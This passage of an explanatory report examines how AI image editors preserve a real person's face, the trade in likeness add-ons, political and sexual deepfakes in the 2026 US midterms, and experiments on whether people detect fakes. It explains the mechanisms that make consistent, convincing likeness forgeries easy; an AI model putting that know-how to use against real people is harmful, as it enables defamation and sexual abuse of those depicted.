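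The code is a summary, so it can lose details. It can also capture things unrelated to identity. When Garibi and colleagues blended the codes of two people, the pose and layout of the picture sometimes changed along with the face.

### Reading the photograph directly

Current editors do not need a separate face code. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026), in *VETO*, explain how two open-weight editors, FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit, use a reference photograph. The software cuts the encoded photograph into small pieces and places them in one long sequence with the words of the instruction and the pieces of the unfinished picture. At each step, every piece of the new picture can draw on every piece of the photograph, through an operation called attention. The weight that piece $i$ gives to piece $j$ is

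$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $q_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers that describes what content is relevant to piece $i$, and $k_j$ is a list that describes what piece $j$ contains. The closer the match, the larger the weight, and all the weights for one piece add up to 1. A patch of the yacht picture that is turning into Marsh's left eye can therefore take most of its detail from the left eye in her portrait. The model can do this without having been trained on Marsh because it learned to copy from reference images in general. The same mechanism carries over a jacket or a lapel pin.

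Grebe and colleagues built a test of 300 edits to evaluate a cloak that disrupts this attention, and their results on uncloaked pictures show how well the editors work. Half the edits change an existing scene and half place the subject in a new one. Human raters were supposed to fail an edit if it lost the subject's identity or had faults that made it unconvincing. They judged 89 per cent of FLUX.2's edits successful in each half. For the smaller FIBO-Edit, the figures were 86 per cent within the existing scene and 59 per cent in a new one.

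So for the stronger editor, placing a person in a new scene was no harder than altering the original one. But the people in the test were AI-generated. This kept real people out of defamatory scenes, though it also meant that no rater had seen the subjects anywhere else. A voter who has watched Marsh on television for years is a stricter judge. If the source image is a frontal portrait, for instance, the editor has to fill in her profile, and that voter may notice if it is wrong.

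### Scoring a likeness

Developers usually measure identity preservation with face recognition software. A network such as ArcFace turns each face into a code, a list of several hundred numbers scaled to length 1, and the score is the cosine similarity of two codes, which for codes of length 1 is their dot product. Alper and colleagues average this over $k$ generated pictures:

$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i \cdot e_{\text{real}}$$

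Suppose the codes had only three numbers, and Marsh's real portrait had the code $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$. One yacht picture has the code $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and scores $0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96$, close to a perfect match. Another has the code $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ and scores only $0.48$. The average is $0.72$, but a forger needs only one good picture, so the best score in a batch is more informative about the threat than the average.

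An image that gets a high score from a face recognition network may still fail to convince people. Developers train these networks to match the same face across changes of lighting, expression and age, so the networks learn to ignore some of the things that make a picture look wrong.

Garibi and colleagues found that the two-step version of FLUX.1 Kontext scored slightly higher than their own method for keeping the same face across new pictures. Yet human participants thought the Garibi method kept the face more consistent in 76 per cent of comparisons and closer to the original person in 70 per cent. Kontext's visible flaws may have influenced those judgements, but viewers outside a study do not assess a face separately from the picture around it either.

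The scores may also be less reliable for some groups of people. Alper and colleagues found that their tests predicted likeness less well for women and for people labelled Black. They name bias in the face recognition codes as one possible reason.

A fake with a mediocre score can still do harm. If the caption names Marsh and the woman on deck wears Marsh's usual red jacket, many readers will probably assume it is her.

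### Editing the identity code itself

Latent-Identity Tuning, a method Garibi and colleagues published in July 2026, edits the code that stores a person's identity before the generator produces an image. Every later picture then shows the same altered person, whereas an ordinary editor changes only one picture.

The researchers find the tokens that control the lips, for example, by crudely pasting another person's lips onto a photograph, encoding both versions and seeing which tokens change most. Five to ten pairs are enough, and the resulting tokens work for any face. Skin tone and freckles cover too much of the face for pasting, so the researchers test whether each token alone can predict the attribute, and keep the tokens that predict it correctly at least 70 per cent of the time.

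How many tokens they edit makes a large difference. Changing a single token did little beyond altering eye colour. Changing all of them produced strong effects, such as ageing, but tended to alter several parts of the face together. A chosen subset worked best for most purposes and could open or close the eyes by degrees. The same subsets allow part of one face to move to another. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are two people's tokens for the lips, the software uses

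$$z = (1-\beta)\,z_A + \beta\,z_B$$

and leaves the other tokens alone. With $\beta = 0.3$, the first person's lips move about a third of the way towards the second's.

In the main test, the researchers applied up to 12 edits to each of 20 faces and placed every edited person in 13 scenes, from a pavement café to a spacecraft, producing more than 3,000 pictures. On the simpler edits, such as adding a beard, their method scored 0.47 or 0.49 for consistency, depending on the encoder, while two earlier methods for the same task scored 0.25 and 0.31. The method separates parts of the face less well when the encoder has too few tokens. Each token then covers several parts, so swapping tokens between people changes more than the user wants.

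This kind of consistency would also help a forger. Six pictures of Marsh on a yacht, from different angles and with the same sunburn in each, are harder to doubt than one because they look like the work of a photographer who was there. Garibi and colleagues acknowledge that their method could produce misleading content or alter someone's likeness without consent. They recommend better detection, watermarks on generated pictures and strict consent rules for reference photographs. But the watermarks and consent rules depend on the goodwill of whoever runs the software, and the method is built on a version of FLUX that anyone can download.

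### From heads of government to local candidates

Presidents and prime ministers were always easy to depict. Thousands of captioned photographs of them are online, so the early models had learned their faces, and anyone with photo-editing software had plenty of material to cut from. A candidate for a county council was partly protected by her obscurity. Typing her name into a model produced a picture of a stranger, and training an add-on to reproduce her face took 20 photographs and a user willing to do the technical work.

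Reference editors remove most of that protection because they need only one clear portrait. Candidates and election officials can hardly avoid publishing one, on a campaign leaflet or a county website.

A fake picture of a local election official also doesn't need to be as accurate as one of a president. Few voters know the local official's face well, so a picture that merely resembles the official portrait may convince them, whereas millions would notice if a president looked slightly wrong. A false picture of a president also attracts fact-checkers within hours, while one of a county clerk may never attract any. A patient person with photo-editing software could already have made either picture, but the clerk's now takes no more skill or time than the president's. This matters most for targets who previously weren't worth an afternoon of editing.

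### The trade in likeness add-ons

The best evidence on whom people choose to depict comes from sites where they share LoRA add-ons. Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, the largest such site, with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the open-weight model Flux came out. By December, 44 per cent of new Flux add-ons on the site were made to reproduce a real person.

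Politics was a small part of this. The 100 most downloaded models depicted actors, musicians, adult performers and internet personalities, and the occupations listed included no politicians. The researchers also labelled 2,083 likeness models by hand across Civitai and a second site, Hugging Face. Of these, 96 per cent depicted women, and many carried tags that pointed to sexual use. Some subjects were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The study examined names, tags and descriptions and generated no images, so it cannot show what people did with the downloads.

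Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, counted a similar number of add-ons for real individuals (33,804) and used language models to identify 8,243 of the people depicted. Among the men, "public figure" was the second most common occupation, after actor. That label is broader than "politician", but it suggests that political likenesses were available to anyone who looked for them.

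Users could also pay for a likeness. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, found that 323 of 4,847 paid requests on Civitai were for a real person's likeness. Users paid an average of five or six dollars per request on the site. Civitai prohibited requests for real people's likenesses in August 2024, but they continued to appear.

In May 2025 the site went further and announced, in *Policy Update* (2025), that it would remove every model and image based on a real person, including public figures, however innocent the content. It attributed the ban to the demands of payment partners and, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, also to new laws in the United States and Europe. The ban removed at least 50,000 models from the site, but not the copies people had already downloaded. 404 Media's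 *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that within about two months users had moved more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, including two of Vladimir Putin. They gave them names such as "Test model" and built a separate website for finding them.

Hugging Face's rules are less clear. Hawkins and colleagues quote a ban on content published without the consent of the people it represents, and conclude that likeness models probably break it. 404 Media later read the policy and found nothing that explicitly forbids them. The policy clearly bans sexual content made without consent. Yet in 2026 Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user was offering more than a dozen add-ons for making sexual images of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and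 a senior judge. On this evidence, the main use of likeness add-ons against political figures is sexual abuse, mostly of women, and a search for false campaign events would miss it.

Bans on likeness add-ons also matter less once an editor can work from a photograph, because a general editor contains no file reproducing one politician that a site could delete. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan cites tests by the watchdog AI Forensics of nine popular image-editing tools that outside developers run on Hugging Face. Given a photograph of a clothed woman and a six-word instruction, seven of the tools produced an image of her undressed.

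### Consent and ordinary uses

Most reasons for keeping a face recognisable are harmless. People want portraits of themselves in places they never visited. Garibi and colleagues note that users often find that such pictures do not match how they see themselves, and finer control could correct this. An advertiser can show one model, with her agreement, in a dozen locations after a single photo session. Satirists also need a likeness, and 404 Media acknowledges that people might want the Putin add-ons to mock him.

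Campaigns have similar needs. With Marsh's approval, her staff could turn one good portrait into matching pictures for posters, leaflets and a website, or show her beside a flood barrier she promises to build. The barrier picture would need a clear label, since some voters might otherwise think the barrier exists.

Consent is also hard to check. Ghosh and colleagues found four paid requests in which the buyer claimed to be the person depicted or that person's spouse. One buyer made the claim only after other users had questioned the request, and the site could not verify any of the claims. Campaign material poses the same problem, because Marsh's official portrait is public and the file is identical whether her staff or an opponent uploads it.

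## Political fakes in circulation and what precise editing adds

Researchers at Purdue University run the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, a collection of political deepfakes and cheapfakes with notes on who appears in each one and what it seems to be for. The database is a useful record of these purposes, but it can't show how common each one is because it includes only fakes that somebody noticed.

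People can also dispute why someone made a picture, which is usually harder to settle than how much of it is false. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that when New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI advertisement from a Republican campaign for governor, the candidate called the advertisement satire.

### Altered photographs

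On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer and activist, over a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota, where an official of the immigration agency ICE is a pastor. Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph of an agent leading Levy Armstrong away, looking calm. About half an hour later the official White House account on X posted a version of the same photograph in which she was sobbing. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) used image search tools and found no earlier copy of either version.

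According to the digital rights group EFF, the edit darkened her skin and rearranged her features to make her look distraught. Futurism reported that everything else stayed the same, including her body position, the agent and the background. The White House added a caption calling her a "far-left agitator" but did not label the picture as altered. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* notes that the alteration is apparent only beside the original. One of her lawyers, who was at the arrest, told The Intercept that she had not been crying. The next day she released her own video of the arrest, Fortune (2026) reported.

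The White House did not deny the edit. Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director, wrote on X: "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." A spokesperson told NOTUS that the account often posts memes, and added that pictures of detainees the president had shown reporters that week were not digitally altered. Neither Dorr nor the spokesperson named the person or program responsible. Google's detector for its own watermark first indicated that Google's AI had altered the picture, but in a later test it classified the same picture as authentic. Google did not explain the discrepancy when The Intercept asked about it.

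Much of what the account posts can fairly be called "memes". Fortune (2026) reports that official channels have regularly posted cartoon-like AI images, and that this picture caused new alarm because it was realistic. Anyone can recognise a cartoon, but a viewer who saw only the White House version of the arrest had no reason to suspect that Levy Armstrong had been calm.

The published accounts do not establish whether anyone asked for the darker skin. It may have been deliberate, or it may have been entanglement, where someone asked an editing tool only for tears and the tool changed her skin tone along with her expression. The difference matters a great deal in judging the person who made the picture, but it does not change what viewers saw.

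Opponents of the administration have altered photographs too. Anti-ICE activists shared pictures in which AI had "unmasked" immigration officers, a tactic The American Prospect calls ill-advised because AI invents facial features. An image editor can preserve a face it has a picture of, but it cannot recover one hidden behind a mask. The result puts a made-up face on a real officer in a real scene, and a stranger who resembles that face could be blamed for what the officer did.

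A picture that Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, posted on 9 June 2026 is harder to classify. It seemed to show a female version of James Talarico, a Democratic state legislator running for the US Senate. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that Google's chatbot Gemini labelled the picture as wholly or mostly produced or altered by Google's own AI. That could mean either an edited photograph or an entirely new picture, and Tuquero identifies no original. The Advocate's *Republicans cannot stop generating images of James Talarico as a woman* describes a picture that Abbott posted on a Wednesday, which attacked Talarico's climate bill and showed him as the New York congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Since 9 June was a Tuesday, this may be a different picture.

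Abbott's picture ridicules Talarico, and it works even if nobody believes it. But Talarico must still be recognisable after the edit changes his sex. In Shen and colleagues' 2020 tests on GAN faces, changing the sex lost more of the likeness than ageing the face or adding a smile did.

### Invented scenes

Over the Easter weekend of 2026, Abbott and Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, were both fooled by a fake picture of an American serviceman after his supposed rescue in Iran, and shared it. Abbott wrote "This is so awesome" to 1.4 million followers and later deleted the post, according to the San Antonio Current. No politician appears in the picture, but the two who shared it gave it a far larger audience than the account that first circulated it. Precise control contributed little here, since any text-driven generator since 2022 could draw a soldier nobody knows.

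Fake scenes that include real people need those people's likenesses. In the 2026 race for a US Senate seat in Michigan, a political action committee called Front Line Action ran an advertisement with a fake family photograph of the Democratic candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, with the podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in niqabs. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reports that the advertisement disclosed its use of AI in writing and aloud, and that the group defended it as grounded in El-Sayed's public statements and in documented reporting. A fake family photograph is an odd way to present documented facts, because it looks like private evidence that someone has found and leaked.

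The best-known foreign examples are more obviously fake. Before Indonesia's election in 2024, the deputy chairman of the Golkar party posted a video in which Suharto, the country's longtime dictator, endorsed the party's candidates. Suharto died in 2008, so few viewers can have thought the video was real. Michigan Public (2024) also reports that Suharto's son-in-law, who had Golkar's support, won the presidency soon afterwards, but this is not evidence that the video helped him. The same report found that AI memes were widespread in India's election that year, including some that friends had forwarded to a trader at a bazaar in Jaipur. Daepp and colleagues heard similar accounts from people they interviewed in India and Taiwan. None of these cases involves a subtly altered photograph.

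### Sexualised fakes of women

In 2024, the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, searched deepfake websites for sexual material depicting members of the US Congress. It found more than 35,000 mentions of it, covering 26 members, 25 of them women. Those 25 were nearly one in six of the women then in Congress. Several mentions can refer to the same file, but the imbalance between women and men is too large for double counting to explain.

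People made sexual composites of public women long before AI by pasting a head onto another body. Current AI editors don't require a matching body or any skill at blending skin and light. The tests by AI Forensics needed only one photograph of a clothed person and a six-word prompt. Unlike a fake campaign event, a sexual fake of a legislator harms her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so a fact-check doesn't help her.

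### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Most of the political fakes Americans saw in 2026 were paid advertisements, and nearly all of these were videos. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, counted them through the year. The first two rows come from the project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) and the third from Solender.

| Count published or running to | AI ads identified | Spending on them, in millions of dollars |
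|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about 20 |
| 4 September 2026 | at least 164 | just under 80 |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | 137 |

After the vote on 3 November, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the final sum was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle. This implies a 2024 total of at most about $62,000, which is so small that the multiple is less informative than the 2026 sum itself. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were responsible for 90 per cent of the ads, up from 80 per cent in the September count.

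The totals are too low, as the Wesleyan researchers acknowledge. They found ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for images that looked artificial, and 69 per cent of the ads they had identified by September carried no disclaimer. The most precise edits are the least likely to be counted this way. The method is good at catching an ad that puts a senator in a scene he was never in, but it would probably miss one that altered real footage to make an opponent look a little greyer or more tired.

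Talarico was a frequent target. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, released a video in which an artificial Talarico reads his old posts on X aloud. The posts were real, but he never recorded himself reading them. In June a conservative group called Citizens for Sanity posted six ads over several days. In one he wears a dress and sings about transgender children, and in another he is a dishevelled street preacher with a sign around his neck. The ads got about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook, according to Tuquero. Later Paxton, his Republican opponent, ran an ad in which Talarico defaces a Bible with a crayon. Walker found that the script combined real remarks about God and biological sex, took some out of context and changed some of the wording.

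In Georgia, the Senate Leadership Fund, a committee aligned with Senate Republicans, ran a series of ads showing the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments, mocking his reported campaign spending on hair and makeup. The ads did not disclose that AI had made the scenes, and Ossoff called for their immediate removal. In Kentucky, an ad contained several deepfakes of Zach Dembo, a Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives, including one of him only staring into the camera. Dembo told Solender that he had expected lies about his record but "did not expect them to lie about my appearance".

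Fact-checkers are badly equipped to handle his complaint. They can compare a quotation with a transcript, but a stare contains no claim to check. It can still make viewers think a man is cold or strange.

Democrats used the technology less. Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman from Texas, posted a cartoon video of herself and President Trump as babies, one of several AI videos from both parties that The Texas Tribune (2026) reviewed during the state's primaries. By October, Democrats elsewhere were avoiding AI ads and campaigning against Republicans' AI ads as proof that the party did not care about the truth, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026).

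### What older tools could not have done

Marginal risk is the harm a technology makes possible beyond what older tools already allowed. For a faked picture, this means comparing it with what someone could have made in the same time using photo-editing software or only a false caption.

By this test, some alarming pictures add very little. An earlier mailer in Texas attacked Dade Phelan, then the Republican speaker of the state's House, with a picture of him embracing the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Its makers had pasted his head onto the body of another Democrat, Hakeem Jeffries. Photo-editing software has made this possible for decades, though Hoodline (2026) blames cheap generative tools. In 2026 Republican ads again showed opponents beside Democrats whom many voters dislike, such as Hillary Clinton and Ocasio-Cortez, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million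 in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). A moving scene is harder to splice than a mailer, but the accusation is the same as in the Phelan picture.

The altered arrest picture of Levy Armstrong is the best evidence that precise editing adds something a false caption cannot. The real photograph showed her calm and would have contradicted a caption saying that she wept, so the edit changed her face to match the story. A retoucher can darken skin in a few minutes, but turning a composed face into a sobbing one without visible joins is slow work even for an expert, and the altered version appeared half an hour after the original. Nobody has settled which program made it. The inference that it was a modern AI editing tool rests on the speed and quality of the edit and on one of two contradictory watermark tests.

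Using a real photograph also made the edit easier to expose, because Noem had already published the original to a large audience. Reporters compared the two and exposed the edit the same day. A forger who holds the only copy of the original would not run that risk. If a campaign worker takes a picture at a small meeting and alters it before posting, reporters have nothing to compare it against unless someone else photographed the meeting. No such case has come to light, which could mean either that such edits are rare or that they have gone undetected.

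Campaigns are plainly using the ability to keep a face constant from scene to scene. The Citizens for Sanity ads show the same lifelike Talarico in a dress, as a preacher and at a border fence, and the Georgia ads do something similar with Ossoff. With older software, each new scene would have needed a lookalike or a lot of frame-by-frame work. But each series consists of separate jokes about one man. None of the 2026 cases includes the more worrying use of consistency, a matching set of pictures of one false event. Abbott's Talarico memes, which the San Antonio Current describes as a constant barrage, aren't such a set either. One of them, a black-and-white picture of a "two-faced" Talarico, could not pass as one of a series of photographs of a real event.

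**Quick revision.** Speed is well documented. The two arrest pictures came half an hour apart, and the six ads appeared within days. Outsiders cannot see whether someone adjusted a fake repeatedly until it looked right, because that happens before publication. After a fact-check, a forger could also remove the flaw that gave the fake away and post it again. That would be an advantage over older methods, but no case shows anyone doing it.

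**Versions for different audiences.** An editor that changes one attribute at a time could cheaply put the same candidate in front of a mosque for one group of voters and an oil well for another. This use against voters is still a hypothesis, with no 2026 case to support it. The nearest example is the approved dubbing of speeches that Daepp and colleagues found in India, which involved sound rather than images. Tailored fakes would be hard to find because each version would reach few people, and the Wesleyan count relies partly on ads that journalists have noticed.

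**Lower skill and cost.** Republicans told Axios in April 2026 that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than conventional ones. Adrian Shelley of the campaign group Public Citizen told Tuquero that such falsehoods would once have required "a full movie studio". That is true of a video of a senator singing, but much less true of a still picture. The large sums in the Wesleyan count are for showing the ads, not making them. By October they averaged more than 600,000 dollars per identified ad, and a group with that much money could always have paid a retoucher.

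Lower cost should therefore matter most for attackers with no money and for targets nobody would have paid to attack. The evidence for both is weak. Dembo, a candidate for the House, is the least famous politician among these cases, and a committee with presidential backing paid for the ad against him. An altered picture of a school board candidate in a neighbourhood Facebook group would reach neither the Wesleyan researchers nor the national press. The prediction that cheap editing exposes local officials is sensible, but it cannot be tested with the available records.

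Some of the added harm comes when people dismiss real evidence as fake. According to The American Prospect, people dismissed as fabricated real videos of Alex Pretti confronting immigration officers in Minneapolis days before he died in another encounter with them. Nate Persily, who studies law and technology at Stanford, told Walker that he worries less about people being duped than about bad actors calling real evidence a deepfake. Widely known image-editing tools make that excuse more plausible, and an altered photograph from the White House makes it more plausible still. Doubt had already spread to other official photographs by the time the White House spokesperson felt the need to add that they were genuine.

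### The case that cheapfakes are enough

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reviewed 78 deepfakes from elections around the world in 2024 and concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. For each of the others, they estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring a photo editor, a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost a modest amount. They argue more broadly that misinformation mostly succeeds with people who already agree with its message, and that improving the fakes changes little because a crude one satisfies these people as well as a perfect one.

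PolitiFact found that AI did not upend the 2024 American election, despite fears that it would. Tuquero writes that bad actors still relied largely on older techniques, such as misrepresented and staged images. VICE reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found almost no evidence that AI had affected that year's European elections.

Several of the 2026 cases also fit the argument. Talarico once said that the southern border should have "a giant welcome mat out front, and a lock on the door". Citizens for Sanity showed an artificial Talarico rolling out the mat for a group of armed men, with no lock. But Paxton and other critics had already been quoting the remark without its second half, a deception that required only cutting the quotation short. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, made a similar point about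 the ad with the Bible, telling Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to rely on the real quotations.

The jump in spending since 2024 doesn't measure the effect of better image editors either. Campaigns held back in 2024 partly because they feared how the press and public would react, according to a study Tuquero cites from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington policy group. Isabel Linzer, an analyst there, thinks the president's own regular use of AI images has made the practice normal. If she is right, some of the growth would have happened even with the tools of 2024.

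The 2026 arrest picture weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that political fakes have ready substitutes. They estimated the cost of producing each fake by other means, and by that measure the arrest picture was cheap to replace. They had less reason to consider how long the replacement would take. News of an arrest is freshest in the first hour, and a retoucher who delivers the next morning misses most of the audience. The political gain from the picture also didn't depend on fooling people who already disliked Levy Armstrong. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer whom The Intercept consulted, thought that it made her look weak and scared and that some people might read this as guilt. He said it could possibly prejudice the case against her. Potential jurors would then be affected without having gone looking for misinformation.

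The claim about demand is also weaker when the source is official. People who don't seek out rumours still look at a government's photograph of an arrest, and most of them don't usually check it. Demand explains even less about sexualised fakes. People had wanted those for decades, but the work of making them limited how many were made.

There is almost no evidence on whether the midterm ads changed any votes. In late October, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that their electoral and social impact was yet to be seen. The figures published after the vote cover only spending and sponsors, which measure supply, so Kapoor and Narayanan could still be entirely right about persuasion, and campaigns could have spent 187 million dollars on ads that did not work.

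## What fake and subtly altered images do to voters

Most of the evidence on how fakes affect voters comes from experiments, in which researchers show a fake to some people and something else to others, and compare their answers. Researchers rely on experiments because they can't measure these effects from campaign spending or catalogues of fakes. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), for example, lists many AI impersonations of Keir Starmer, the prime minister at the time, announcing fees for toilets or taxes on Christmas decorations, but its researchers could not assess how far these had affected public attitudes.

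The experiments measure several different things, including whether viewers detect a fake and whether it changes their opinion of the politician shown. A low detection rate is not evidence of persuasion, because viewers may miss an edit without changing their opinion of anyone. They may also think less of a politician after seeing a picture they recognise as fake.

### Telling real pictures from fake ones

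The largest recent test is Microsoft's *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025). It covers one week of an online game in August 2024, in which about 12,500 people judged some 287,000 pictures. Players were right 62 per cent of the time. About two-thirds of the pictures they saw were AI images, so a player who called everything fake would have scored slightly higher.

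Players got fewer than half right for two kinds of picture, GAN portraits and inpainted photographs, in which a model replaces one region of a real picture. To make the inpainted photographs, the Microsoft team picked an object or area at random, had one model describe it, and had Stable Diffusion XL draw a replacement from the description. Most of the pixels stayed real, as they do when a forger gives Helen Marsh a grin at the flood memorial. But these edits swapped an object for another of the same description, so most of them carried no false message. The team also did not match the difficulty of the pictures across generators, and it warns against ranking the generators by these scores.

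The hardest pictures to judge in the game were real photographs. Players did worst on an archive photograph of American troops in Afghanistan, which only 12.6 per cent judged correctly. The light in it looks unnatural, and a helicopter's blades appear still because of the fast shutter speed.

Scores in other tests depend heavily on which pictures the researchers chose. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people correctly identified 76 per cent of AI images and 74 per cent of photographs, but the rate for individual AI images ranged from 32 to 99 per cent. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately chose difficult pictures, and his 165 users scored 54 per cent. Images from the newest generators are even harder to identify. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, showed 136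 people photographs typical of consumer disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, along with AI versions. Accuracy was 64.8 per cent overall but 48.5 and 51.0 per cent on the two strongest generators, which is no better than guessing. Their test did not include faces, which Microsoft's players found easier to judge than landscapes.

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to precise editing. An inpainting model often slightly changes pixels outside the region it was asked to edit. For *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), researchers made a second version of each edited picture, with the original pixels restored outside that region. They then showed 153 people one picture at a time and asked whether it was real or edited. People were right about 71.6 per cent of the real photographs, 63.8 per cent of the ordinary edits and 56.2 per cent of the edits with restored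 surroundings.

Raw percentages mix the ability to see a difference with the habit of answering "edited". A standard measure separates the two:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of edited pictures that people called edited, $F$ is the share of real pictures that they wrongly called edited, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A $d'$ of zero means guessing. Here $F$ was 0.284, so $d'$ was 0.92 for the ordinary edits and 0.73 for the restored ones. People could still spot edits, but less well when the rest of the picture was untouched. This is good evidence that precision helps a forger, although a careful retoucher with older software could also leave the rest of a photograph alone.

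Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, tested the size and plausibility of edits separately. He altered 60 photographs with an AI editor and tracked the eyes of 59 people through their webcams as they judged the results. In one picture, he replaced a dog with either a cat, which was plausible, or a toaster of the same size, which was not. Participants judged only about half of the edited pictures correctly. They spent more of their viewing time on larger edits, but an implausible edit roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. People often looked straight at a plausible edit and still accepted the picture as real.

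Deng's small edits covered 5 to 10 per cent of the picture, and a mouth in a photograph of a podium covers far less. A grin is also common on a politician's face. But people look at faces more carefully than at dogs, and a grin at a memorial is out of place. The experiment used no political pictures, so it can only suggest how voters would do.

All these tests also tell people to look for fakes, but voters scrolling through their phones get no such prompt. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a post containing an AI-generated recording of Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army. Only 10.3 per cent of the comments mentioned the use of AI. Most people who distrusted the post did so because it clashed with their politics, and some believed the recording but rejected the story that came with it. People who comment on such posts are not typical, and this fake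 was audio rather than an image. Still, test scores probably overstate how often people catch a fake in ordinary life, particularly one that suits their views.

### Deepfakes against other falsehoods

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with a professional actor and industry partners to make deepfake videos of a politician in invented scandals, and compared them with the same falsehoods in audio and text. *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?*, a summary of the study, names the politician as Elizabeth Warren and reports that the video deceived 42 per cent of people, the audio 44 per cent and the text 42 per cent. The videos made people feel more negative about her, but Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that other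 fake news and ordinary attack advertisements had a similar effect.

The result supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that better fakes change little. But the study dates from 2021 and covers a politician most Americans already had an opinion about.

*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) is the most useful comparison of techniques, because every fake in it carried the same false message. The researchers showed 802 Austrians one of four Facebook posts about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The posts were based on a real interview in which she spoke about Christian values. One version added only a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. The cheapfake had the same caption and spliced in sound from her other interviews. For the deepfake, a voice imitator recorded a false statement and an app matched her lips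 to it.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that she favoured Christian refugees and how much integrity she had.

| Version of the post | Belief in the false claim | Her integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Real video, accurate caption | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Real video, false caption | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Cheapfake | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | 4.01 | 3.54 |

The deepfake was the least credible of the four, about a point below the real video on a seven-point scale. It still raised belief in the claim, as the cheapfake did, and it was the only version that clearly damaged her reputation. The damage was about 0.3 of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), which researchers usually call a small effect. However, the three fakes did not differ reliably from one another in either column. The experiment therefore shows that a deepfake can do harm, but not that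 it does more harm than a cheapfake.

In other experiments, too, disbelief only partly protected politicians. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study of more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, in which altered video made Nancy Pelosi seem to sympathise with the rioters who stormed the Capitol. Reputations suffered even when viewers realised that the videos were fake. Weikmann and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dan (2025), in which an invented politician's reputation suffered whether the video was faked with simple or sophisticated methods. Hameleers (2024), in *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation*, found that people did not consider faked video more credible than the same disinformation in another form.

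A fake might do more harm if its maker aimed it at the people most likely to be swayed. In *Do Microtargeted Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2021) showed some of 278 participants a deepfake that discredited a Dutch Christian Democratic politician. Those who saw it rated him 4.31 on average, against 4.62 in the control group, a gap of about 0.3 of a standard deviation. Their opinion of his party did not change.

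The researchers also looked at the group a hostile campaign would have targeted, strongly religious people who had voted for the politician's party. Their rating of him was 4.72 with the deepfake and 5.43 without it, and their rating of the party was also lower with it. This larger gap is only weak evidence for targeting. According to the study's supplementary file, neither strongly religious people nor the party's voters showed a reliable drop as a whole, so the result depends on people who belong to both groups. The probability of such a gap arising by chance was 0.04 on a one-sided test, which assumes beforehand that the deepfake could not have helped him. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, which most researchers do not consider statistically significant.

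Nearly all these fakes put false words into a politician's mouth. None of them changed an expression or an object in a still photograph.

### Whether a warning undoes the effect

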